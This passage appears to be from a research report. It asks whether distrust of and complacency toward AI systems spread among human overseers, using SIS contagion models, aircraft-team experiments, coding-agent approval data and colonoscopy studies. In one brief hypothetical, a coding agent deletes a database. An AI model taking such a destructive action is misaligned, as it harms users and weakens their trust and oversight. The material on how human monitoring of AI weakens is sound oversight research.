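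Guo and colleagues' participants did not treat their two drones as one system, since their average trust rose to 0.83 for one and fell to 0.46 for the other. Some trust or distrust could still have spilled over from one drone to the other, but the TIP model would not capture it because it keeps a separate total for each drone.

Many AI overseers use more than one system, so distrust could spread both from one system to another and from one person to another. Suppose an engineer sees one coding agent delete a database and begins to distrust a second agent. This may be reasonable if both agents run on the same model, but unwarranted if they don't. In an SIS-type model of distrust in the second agent, the engineer is a spontaneous case, because no colleague passed the distrust on. If the engineer then warns someone who uses only the second agent, the engineer can infect that person in the usual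 sense, even though the second agent has made no mistake. To trace such a case, a company would have to ask people which system they distrust and what first made them doubt it.

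## Aircraft teams in which a member voices distrust of the AI

The pairs in the drone experiment exchanged ratings, and nobody was trying to influence anyone. Wen Duan, Nathan McNeese, Jamie Gorman and colleagues have instead studied teams in which one member deliberately spreads trust or distrust of an AI teammate. In their experiment with two linked teams, distrust spread more easily than trust. These studies are more relevant to oversight than studies of moods or health forums because the participants share an AI system. But the participants worked alongside the AI and it was not their job to check it, and the results have little bearing on complacency.

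### A crew with an AI on board

In the group's experiments, a crew of three operates a simulated, remotely piloted aircraft and has to photograph a series of targets while avoiding hazards. They sit at separate stations and communicate by text chat. The navigator plans the route and tells the others about each target. The pilot sets the speed and altitude. The photographer chooses the camera settings and may need to negotiate a different altitude with the pilot before the aircraft reaches the target. If the aircraft passes a target before the photographer has a good picture, the photographer can ask the pilot to turn back. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes.

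An AI can take the role of pilot or navigator. A hidden person may play the AI's part, a technique called Wizard of Oz, so that researchers can control what the "AI" does. To spread trust or distrust, the researchers have a human or AI teammate express it through chat messages and behaviour. For example, a navigator might warn the photographer that the AI pilot gets altitudes wrong, and then ask the pilot to confirm every setting. If others come to share this teammate's attitude, homophily is a much less likely explanation than it was in Framingham, because the researchers choose which attitude the teammate expresses.

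Distrust is easier to introduce into a team than to measure as it spreads. Researchers usually ask people how much they trust the AI, but *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing surveys may miss what is distinctive about teams that include an AI. Most surveys were designed to measure trust between people or in simpler automation.

Members of the group have also developed a measure that uses the simulator's records, without questioning the crew. For every second of a mission, it calculates how much the combined actions of two crew members reveal about the state of the whole team, a quantity called mutual information. This would be 1 bit if the team had two equally likely states and the pair's actions always revealed which one it was in, and zero if their actions revealed nothing about it.

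The developers expected a pair's influence on the team to fall after someone spread distrust. In one crew, the influence of the photographer and navigator pair fell considerably, but that of the pilot and navigator pair rose. In another, the photographer and navigator pair's influence fell during a mission in which the navigator spread distrust to the photographer. Two crews can only illustrate how the measure works. Influence might also change because a crew has learned the task or reached a difficult target, so interpreting a change requires a comparison with crews in which nobody spread distrust.

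### Whose opinion people adopt

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams where a human or AI teammate spread trust in or distrust of an AI. They found that these attitudes spread more readily when the person or AI expressing them seemed trustworthy. Interviews can reveal reasons that a rating would miss, but they rely on people knowing what influenced them and cannot measure how large the influence was.

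*You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and de Jong, 2025) reports a similar pattern in two quantitative studies. One was an online experiment with people who had work experience. The other was an observational study in which participants had a financial incentive and worked with an AI that had a physical form. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy. The experiment is better evidence that a teammate's trust influences the participant's, because two people in the observational study may have reached the same opinion separately after observing the same AI.

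This seems to conflict with the drone experiment in which trust spread no more between friends than between strangers. The difference may be that those strangers gave each other no reason to doubt their competence. People may listen to anyone who seems reasonably competent and ignore only those who don't.

The SIS equation can account for differences in credibility in a large department. Suppose half of the staff are credible and would each make 0.5 colleagues distrustful per week if everyone else were susceptible, while the other half would each persuade only 0.1. If both halves are equally likely to become distrustful and to recover, the equation needs only the average rate, β = 0.3. With γ = 0.2, R0 is 1.5 and distrust settles at 33%. In a small team, however, the spread depends heavily on who becomes distrustful first, because a credible person would initially persuade 2.5 colleagues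 per episode of distrust and a person with little credibility would persuade 0.5.

In the SISa model, an AI that spreads distrust of another AI raises the spontaneous rate, a, at which overseers become distrustful without catching it from one another. For example, if an automated code reviewer keeps sending every engineer warnings that a coding agent is unreliable, engineers can become distrustful even when none of their colleagues are. The overseers' recovery rate does not apply to the reviewer, because it is not one of the overseers.

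*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), a smaller study, had 42 participants play a resource allocation game with an AI and a human confederate, a member of the research team who pretended to be a participant. The researchers had trained the confederate to express high, neutral or low trust. Lower trust was associated with more mirroring of words, which the researchers interpret as a response to uncertainty. Shared vocabulary in a company's chat logs may therefore not show that distrust has spread. Two engineers who both start calling an agent "flaky" may agree about it, or one may be echoing the other while deciding what to think.

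### Distrust within a team and between teams

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the aircraft task to two linked teams in *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"*. Each team had two humans and one AI, and the 40 participants were in different parts of the United States. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Within a team, people developed trust or distrust through direct interaction. Between teams, they were more vulnerable to distrust they heard about by word of mouth.

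If direct interaction includes working with the AI, some of the distrust within a team may be spontaneous, because crewmates see the same mistakes and could each lose trust independently. Word of mouth between teams is better evidence of contagion.

Participants also favoured their own team, both in how much they trusted whoever was spreading the attitude and in their team-level trust. Word of mouth mattered more between teams despite this bias. People know less about another team's AI, so they have less experience of their own to weigh against a warning, as in the model of the drone experiment.

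Bias against outsiders could stop distrust from persisting. Consider two large departments of equal size. If everyone else were susceptible, each distrustful person would make 0.15 people per week distrustful in their own department and 0.10 in the other. With a recovery rate of γ = 0.2 per week, distrust would die out in either department alone, because R0 would be 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. When the departments interact, R0 is (0.15 + 0.10)/0.2 = 1.25, and distrust settles at 20% in both. If people gave half as much weight to warnings from the other department, the rate between departments would fall to 0.05 and R0 to 1, and distrust would slowly die out.

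The finding that trust also spreads is awkward for the SIS model, in which only the infected state is contagious. Let β be the rate at which a distrustful person makes others distrustful, and let ρ be the rate at which a trusting person wins distrustful colleagues back. If people also recover by themselves at the rate γ, the distrustful share i changes at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − ρi(1 − i) − γi = (β − ρ)i(1 − i) − γi

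When trust also spreads between colleagues, at rate ρ, the model is the SIS equation with β − ρ in place of β. With β = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, distrust settles at 50%, as it would if β were 0.4 and trust did not spread. An analyst who only counted distrustful people could therefore fit the SIS model perfectly and wrongly conclude that colleagues have no effect on recovery. In this example, colleagues cause a fifth of all recoveries once distrust has settled at 50%, because each distrustful person recovers alone at a rate of 0.2 a week and through colleagues at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a week.

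Prediction 4, that recovery doesn't depend on colleagues, can therefore be false for individuals even when the SIS model fits the department's overall curve. Whether contact increases or reduces distrust depends on which attitude spreads faster. Suppose people become distrustful on their own at a rate of a = 0.05 a week and recover on their own at 0.2 a week. Without contact, 20% would be distrustful in the long run. Contact raises this to 39% if distrust spreads faster than trust by 0.2 a week (β − ρ = 0.2), and lowers it to 12% if distrust spreads slower by the same amount.

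The two-team experiment suggests that β is the higher of the two rates, but the asymmetry could have other causes. If most people trust an AI when they first meet it, praise from a teammate can't raise their trust much. Warnings may also be more specific than praise. A photographer learns more from "It gave us the wrong altitude twice" than from "it's been fine". To separate these explanations, researchers could give some participants a poor first impression of the AI and make the praise as detailed as the warnings.

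The 40 participants also do not provide 40 independent results, because people in linked teams influence each other. If all four humans in each pair of linked teams were participants, there were only ten pairs.

None of these designs estimates a recovery rate or a threshold. To estimate a recovery rate, researchers would need the person spreading distrust to stop voicing it while they kept asking everyone else how much they trusted the AI, ideally for weeks. To estimate a threshold, they would need many larger groups with different amounts of contact. In a team with only two humans, distrust that passes from one to the other can't spread further unless the team has contact with another team, so the experiment can show transmission but not whether distrust would keep spreading.

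Attitudes might also spread without affecting performance. Duan's CV lists a manuscript under review titled *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*. If distrust changes what people say about an AI but not how well they work with it, a company would need to track both opinions and performance to detect the contagion and judge how much it matters.

### How distrust begins and ends in one person

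Distrust can grow even when no teammate sets out to spread it. In an earlier experiment with a simulated AI crew member on a remotely piloted aircraft, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*) found that trust in the AI fell over time. Trust was also lower in teams that performed badly, though this does not show whether poor performance reduced trust or low trust harmed performance.

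People often trust a machine at first and lose trust as they use it. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people with no experience of an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. After working with it, they tended to use it too little, even when it performed better than they did.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a similar effect "algorithm aversion". Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The same researchers later reported that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought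 it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the results are compatible with those of 2015. All of these studies used fairly simple forecasts and estimates, and people may react differently to an AI agent that can explain or correct its errors.

Distrust can also fade. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble and colleagues report that an AI teammate's unethical actions affected nearly every kind of trust they measured, but that trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. The participants kept working with the AI, so they could see how it behaved afterwards.

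Recovery from distrust might not happen at a constant rate. Suppose an overseer distrusts a coding agent whenever less than 95% of the outputs they have seen from it were correct. If the agent gets four changes right and the fifth wrong, its record is 80%, and it needs 15 correct changes in a row to reach 19 out of 20, or 95%. If it gets 40 of its first 200 changes wrong, its record is also 80%, but it needs 600 correct changes in a row. Recovery in this example is slower after a longer bad experience, whereas prediction 4 requires the chance of recovery to be the same however long the distrust has lasted.

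Prediction 5, that recovery leaves no memory, also fails in this example. An overseer who has just recovered has seen 19 correct changes out of 20, and one more error would lower that record to about 90% and make them distrustful again. A colleague who has seen 20 correct changes and no errors would still have a record of just over 95% after the same error. The recovered overseer is therefore more likely to relapse than the colleague is to become distrustful for the first time. Real people may forget old errors or give recent ones more weight, which would weaken this effect. Following participants through a second failure would show whether the effect exists.

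Disuse slows recovery further. An engineer who reviews 40 of the agent's changes a week can see 15 correct ones in about two working days. If distrust leads the engineer to give the agent only two tasks a week, seeing 15 correct changes takes nearly eight weeks. An engineer who stops using the agent sees no new evidence. The same may be true of an overseer who rejects each output and redoes the work by hand, because they might never find out whether the rejected version was correct.

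This would be visible in records of a whole department. Suppose that half of the overseers who become distrustful keep using the system and recover at a rate of 0.5 a week, while the other half mostly avoid it and recover at a rate of 0.05. About 22% of the distrustful overseers would recover in the first week. After ten weeks, nearly all the remaining distrustful overseers would be avoiding the system, and only about 5% of them would recover in the following week. A model with a single recovery rate would predict that the last of the distrust disappears sooner than it would.

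The split between people who keep using a system and people who stop may also help explain a pattern described by the National Academies. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to form two clusters, one high and one low, which their general tendency to trust does not explain well. The SIS model's two states would approximate two clusters better than they would ratings spread evenly across a scale. But the National Academies also cite evidence that distrust is a separate construct from trust, not just its absence. A new employee may have no trust in an AI system because they know nothing about it, and it would be a mistake to count that person as infected with distrust.

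People who stop using an AI no longer see how well it performs, but feedback can supply that evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues eliminated disuse by continuously telling participants how the aid's performance compared with their own, even though participants could not see its individual decisions. An AI oversight team could run the system in the background on work that people do themselves and report how often each was right. Colleagues who still use the system could also provide the missing evidence, in which case recovery would depend on contact with them.

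### When the distrust is accurate

A team benefits when well-founded distrust of an AI system spreads quickly. Calling this spread an infection hides the difference between a team learning about a fault and one passing on a baseless rumour.

The two also follow different rules. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a serious fault. A colleague would warn them with a probability of 80% if the fault existed and 10% if it did not. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the overseer's estimate to

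(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

or 47%. If a second colleague with the same accuracy finds the problem independently, the estimate rises to 88%. If the second colleague is only repeating what the first one said, it should stay at 47%. The SIS model does not make this distinction.

The first independent warning adds 37 percentage points and the second adds 41. Under Prediction 3, a second contact cannot add more than the first, so even an overseer who weighs evidence perfectly can depart from the SIS model without conformity or pressure from the group.

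An overseer can have a reason to distrust an AI system and still be wrong. The National Academies point out that people may distrust a system that performs well because it acts on information they lack. A navigator who cannot see a storm may think an AI pilot has chosen an absurd route. If the navigator warns the rest of the crew, the warning is sincere and specific but wrong. Other crew members could correct it only if they knew about the storm.

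Recovery from distrust should also depend on the system. After a company repairs a fault, continued distrust becomes less justified every week that the system works properly, so a single recovery rate γ cannot describe the periods both before and after the repair. A company would need to record when the system changed and check whether the outputs that distrustful overseers reject are wrong.

The aircraft task could test how far people distinguish warranted distrust of the AI pilot from unwarranted distrust. A teammate would give every crew the same warning about a fault in the pilot and then stop mentioning it, but only half of the crews would have a pilot with that fault. If distrust spread equally far and lasted equally long in both halves, the warning would be acting much like an infection. If distrust faded sooner in the crews whose pilot had no fault, people would be using their own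 observations of the pilot to correct the warning.

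## Coding agents and colonoscopy, where checking and skill change over months of AI use

Experiments with simulated drones and aircraft follow people for hours, but overseers at work may use the same AI system for months. Some records from software development and medicine now cover months of use. Developers with more experience of a coding agent approve more of its actions automatically, and a group of Polish doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after it became part of their routine. Neither finding shows that people influence one another, because nobody recorded whose checking each person could see.

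### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. When Anthropic collected the data below, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the developer had switched to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience:

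| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. In the approval data, new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If that is right, someone who stops approving individual actions has changed how they check the agent and has not become complacent.

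However, interruptions could rise even if people were catching fewer mistakes. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of approval prompts. If a turn contained four prompts on average, that would be 12 rejections per 100 turns. Someone who turned the prompts off would make none of those 12 rejections, while the rise from 5% to 9% would add only four interruptions. This would matter little if most of the rejected actions were harmless, but the published figures do not show whether they were.

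The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve actions automatically from the start. Anthropic says they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

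Interruptions are also only a small part of how developers correct agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but they objected to its work after about 46% of turns, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. They objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet the code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. Developers who often correct an agent may therefore still miss security faults, although the agent may also have written less secure code than people did.

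Some evidence suggests that people can delegate more without losing control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. But an AI model rated expertise partly by what people asked the agent to verify, so some may have been rated as experts because they checked carefully.

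A survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), fits the change-of-method explanation less well. It found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. They did not compensate with more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Their code review could miss an action such as reading a password file, which may leave no trace in the code.

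Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Managers should not assume that checking will improve if bad news about AI spreads through a company. But the survey relied on self-reports and did not follow developers over time.

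### Dangerous commands that people approve

Planting an error and seeing who catches it measures vigilance more directly. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Anthropic reports that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

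Each tester worked through their own session, so they are unlikely to have copied careless colleagues. If the decline reflects a real loss of vigilance, it belongs in the spontaneous rate, a. But the decline could partly reflect differences between testers, since those who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts. Testers may also care less about a practice environment than about their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

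Rejection rates also vary with the type of decision. The same users who reject 3% of approval prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them. Plans may need changing more often than commands do, but the gap is a reason to measure vigilance separately for each type of decision.

Automated reviewers also make approval records less useful for studying people. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its own use of Codex, its coding agent, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a restricted environment and 720 went to an automated reviewer. Only three ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. An analyst who counted approvals in such a company would learn almost nothing about how carefully its engineers check the finished code.

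### Colonoscopy on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge this work by the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used AI to spot growths became worse at finding them without it.

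Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

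| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Adjusting for patients' sex and whether they were over 60 made little difference.

But the trial randomised only the days after AI arrived, so other changes could have caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and heavier workloads reduce vigilance even without AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. In Science Media Centre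 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Trials usually find that AI raises the detection rate, but here the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Busier doctors or different patients could have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. A general loss of effort that the AI only partly offset could also explain the result.

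The rate fell most at the centres where it was originally highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But the rate also fell at the two centres that started lowest, which regression alone would not explain.

### Loss of skill or loss of vigilance

A doctor can miss a growth because they no longer recognise it or because they aren't looking carefully, and the study's results could reflect either, though they are often described as evidence of "deskilling". Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI may make doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. These are mainly failures of vigilance. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and the researchers argue that the skills of such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in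 a few months. They make this point to rule out other causes of decline, but it also counts against a rapid loss of skill from using AI.

A follow-up could show doctors recorded examinations with known growths and pay them for each growth they find. If doctors who had used AI did as well as before, their skill would be intact and the problem would be vigilance at work. If they missed more growths despite trying hard, they would have lost skill. The original study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, a rough sign of effort.

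The distinction affects how an overseer recovers. An inattentive engineer may start catching faults again as soon as a manager announces an audit. An engineer who has forgotten how to find a memory leak needs practice, so the recovery rate, γ, would be much lower. It is unclear how long such losses last. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that early studies of AI and thinking have not established a persistent decline after people stop using the AI.

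The fall in detection was not strictly automation complacency, because the doctors had no AI output to check on those days. A doctor might become less attentive when working without AI but still check the AI's suggestions properly when using it. The study also cannot show whether doctors influenced one another, because all four centres introduced AI within three weeks and the researchers did not record who worked with whom.

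### Colleagues and the decision to use AI

Studies of workplaces have found that people are more likely to try an AI tool when their colleagues use it. Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva tracked the adoption of command-line coding agents among tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. An engineer's odds of trying the Copilot agent were 216% higher if more than a quarter of their "skip-level peers" (colleagues who share the same manager's manager) used it. For someone who would otherwise have a 20% chance of trying it, that means a chance of about 44%.

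This association may arise because engineers under the same senior manager do similar work or receive the same encouragement. According to the software vendor Larridin, the researchers say some of the apparent effects of managers could reflect the organisation's direction. Continued use depended more on whether the tool suited an engineer's work, so people may start and continue for different reasons.

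Workplaces can differ in how much they use AI for reasons other than imitation. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment that gave randomly selected workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft's Copilot. On average, these workers used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest. Pooled data from all 66 firms could therefore make Copilot use look contagious even if nobody had copied anyone.

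Neither study measured checking. Someone may start using an agent on a colleague's recommendation but review its work more carefully than the colleague does. No known workplace study has tested whether overseers check less after seeing others check less. Many teams would lack the records for such a study, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code, so many developers may rarely see how carefully their colleagues check.

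### Estimating the three rates from a team's records

To test whether complacency is contagious, a company would need to know who is complacent each week and whose decisions each person can see. Suppose it randomly assigns some reviewers of AI-written code to see their colleagues' decisions and hides them from the rest. Everyone uses the same AI and shares responsibility in the same way, so that social loafing affects both groups equally. The company could then estimate the rates as follows:

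| Rate | Who to observe | Example | Estimate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Vigilant reviewers who see no colleagues' decisions | 50 become complacent in 1,000 person-weeks | 0.05 |
| β | Vigilant reviewers who see colleagues' decisions, when 30% of those colleagues are complacent | 110 become complacent in 1,000 person-weeks | (0.11 − 0.05)/0.3 = 0.2 |
| γ | Complacent reviewers | 120 recover in 600 person-weeks | 0.2 |

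A person-week is one person observed for one week, so 50 vigilant reviewers would provide 1,000 person-weeks in 20 weeks. The estimate of β would be rough, with a 95% range of about 0.12 to 0.28 even if every case were independent.

Reviewers may also behave differently only because they know others can see them. A better version would show everyone the decisions of three colleagues and randomly change which three each month. Chance would then determine how many complacent colleagues each reviewer sees, which rules out homophily as an explanation. The company could also test predictions 3 and 4 by checking whether a second complacent colleague adds more risk than the first, and whether complacent reviewers recover sooner when they see vigilant ones. If reviewers still discussed the AI over lunch, the estimate of a would still include some contagion.

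Planted errors would show who is vigilant, but only if each reviewer saw enough of them. Suppose vigilant reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and complacent reviewers catch 40%. If the company gave each reviewer five and classed anyone who caught fewer than three as complacent, it would misclassify 6% of vigilant reviewers and 32% of complacent ones. The resulting false recoveries would inflate γ. With 20 planted errors and a cut-off of 13, both misclassification rates would fall to about 3% or less.

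Planting so many errors would also give reviewers who notice good reason to check more and to distrust the AI. If a reviewer sees 40 changes a week and 1% are faulty, adding five planted errors raises the share of faulty changes to 12%. Adding one a week would raise it only to about 3%, but collecting 20 results per person would then take 20 weeks, by which time many people would have changed state. The company would therefore need many reviewers and a statistical model that allows for misclassification. It could also record each week which changes people opened and for how long.

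The errors should vary in difficulty. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that catching an error depends on how detectable it is and whether the overseer can identify it. A skilled reviewer who misses an obvious test deletion probably wasn't paying attention, while a reviewer who catches obvious faults but misses subtle ones may lack skill.

To study distrust, the company would need to give reviewers some outputs it knows to be correct, count how many each person rejects, and regularly ask reviewers how reliable they think the AI is.

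### A model update or a colleague's example

When many overseers change after an update to the AI, the timing can help to show why. Suppose 100 vigilant reviewers receive a more reliable model on the same day, and each then has a 30% chance of becoming complacent each week, whatever their colleagues do. Compare this with a department of 100 in which two people are already complacent and complacency spreads only by contact, with β = 1 per week. If nobody recovers in the first month, the numbers of new cases are:

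| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to the update | 30 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| Contact with complacent colleagues | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

Shared exposure produces the most new cases at the start, because everyone is at risk from the first day, whereas contagion starts slowly while few people can pass it on.

A change Anthropic made to Claude Code on 14 August 2026 is an extreme example of shared exposure. From that day, new sessions on several plans started with an automated reviewer in place of most approval prompts. Whole teams could have stopped approving individual actions that week without anyone copying a colleague or becoming less careful. People who had already chosen a different setting kept it, though some received an offer to switch. If they switched weeks later, after their closest colleagues had, influence would be a more plausible explanation.

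Reviewers who see more of the AI's work may relax sooner on their own, so a delay alone doesn't show that one reviewer influenced another. If complacency is contagious, it should also spread between people who work together. If Maya becomes complacent in week 2, the people who see her decisions should be more likely to become complacent in weeks 3 and 4 than people who use the same model equally often but don't see her decisions.

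This test would be stronger if the company let only one of Tom and Maya, chosen at random, see the other's decisions. If Tom is chosen and seeing a colleague's decisions spreads complacency, Maya's complacency should increase Tom's risk, but his should not increase hers. Shared exposure would not produce this difference. The direction was not random in Framingham, where residents chose which friends to name.

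Influence can also spread too quickly to show up in weekly records. If one engineer posts "the new version is great, I've stopped reading the tests" in a group chat, 30 colleagues may stop reading them that afternoon. Daily records and the time of the post would help separate the effect of the message from the effect of the new version.

Finally, the company could make decisions visible in different teams at different times, in random order. Suppose an update arrives in the same month as one group of teams gains visibility:

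| | Weekly risk of complacency before | Weekly risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that gain visibility | 5% | 13% |
| Teams whose decisions stay hidden | 5% | 9% |

The update seems to have added 4 percentage points to the hidden teams' risk. The other teams' risk rose by 8, so visibility probably added the other 4. When the hidden teams gain visibility a few months later, their risk should rise too, even without another update. If it rises only where the visible colleagues are complacent, and falls where they are vigilant, that would be strong evidence that reviewers copy each other's checking.

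## A simulated population that stops checking AI answers

A simulation can show what would happen if people did copy each other's checking. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer first. When people were more drawn to accepting answers unchecked because their contacts did so, checking almost disappeared. The results show which kinds of influence could make checking collapse, but not how likely a collapse is in a real team, because Biswas did not fit the model to data from people.

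### How the simulated people choose

In the model, an AI answer scores 1 if it is correct, ½ if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each person has a belief about how often the AI gives each kind of answer, and their trust in the AI is the score they expect its answer to get. They value each of the three options at its expected score minus the effort it takes.

Suppose an engineer believes that the AI is correct 60% of the time, partly correct 20% and wrong 20%. Accepting an answer unchecked is then worth 0.6 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.70. Checking can improve on this. Suppose the engineer has a 50% chance of turning a partly correct answer into a correct one. They also have a 60% chance of noticing a wrong answer, and then a 50% chance of solving the task themselves. The expected score from checking is

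0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.81

If the effort of checking costs 0.15, this option is worth 0.66. Suppose that solving the task alone is worth 0.45.

People in the model usually, but not always, choose the most valuable option. The probability of each option is proportional to e^(θ × value), where θ is the person's decisiveness. If θ is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they always choose the best option. When θ is 10, Biswas's usual setting, this engineer accepts the answer unchecked 57% of the time, checks it 38% of the time and works alone 5% of the time.

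### Why people who don't check learn less

Everyone updates their belief about the AI after using it. People who check find out how good the answer was. Biswas assumes that people who don't check learn less from each answer and tend to remember it as better than it was.

Suppose the engineer's trust in the AI is 0.70, based on ten past answers, of which six were correct, two partly correct and two wrong. If the next answer is wrong and the engineer checks it, they add one wrong answer to the record and their trust falls to 0.64. If they accept it unchecked, they might count it as four-tenths of a partly correct answer, which would lower their trust only to 0.69. This assumption is reasonable for AI-written code, which can look fine at first and fail months later. In the simulation, people's trust in a poor AI ended at 0.497 if they learned about it by checking and 0.534 if they did not.

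Past complacency therefore makes future complacency more likely, contrary to prediction 5. An engineer who returns to careful review after months of skipping it still overrates the AI, and is more likely to skip review again than a colleague who never stopped. This effect can fade, because Biswas limits how much past experience counts, but in the model of the drone experiment, opinions become harder to change as experience accumulates.

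### Unchecked use without colleagues

Biswas first simulated people who had no contact with each other. The final results depended on how good the AI was and how hard the tasks were:

| Setting | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.167 |

Overreliance is the average score people lose by accepting faulty answers unchecked. Accepting a wrong answer loses 1 point, and accepting a partly correct one loses ½. Regret is how much worse off people are than someone who knows the AI's true quality and always chooses the best option.

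Neither overreliance nor regret is quite the same as complacency. Suppose an AI is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, and checking its answers isn't worthwhile. A person who accepts every answer has an overreliance of 0.15 but no regret. They are not complacent, because they check as much as the error rate warrants. Regret is closer to the definition of complacency, but it also rises when people distrust a good AI and work alone.

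Prediction 1, that nobody changes without contact, fails here as it did in the monitoring experiments. Hard tasks and a poor AI lead the simulated people to use many answers without checking them, even before they have colleagues to copy.

### Averaging trust with colleagues

Biswas then connected the simulated people so that they could learn from each other. In the DeGroot model, a standard model of such learning, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and their contacts'. Suppose three overseers' trust in an AI is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each gives half of the weight to their own opinion and a quarter to each colleague's. After one round, their trust is 0.675, 0.6 and 0.525. These values are closer together, but their mean is still 0.6.

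Biswas proves that this averaging leaves the mean unchanged whenever everybody's opinion carries the same total weight. The new total is the sum of the old opinions, each multiplied by the total weight that people, including its owner, give it. If that weight is 1 for everyone, the new total equals the old one. Contact can then make people agree about an AI without making them more or less distrustful on average.

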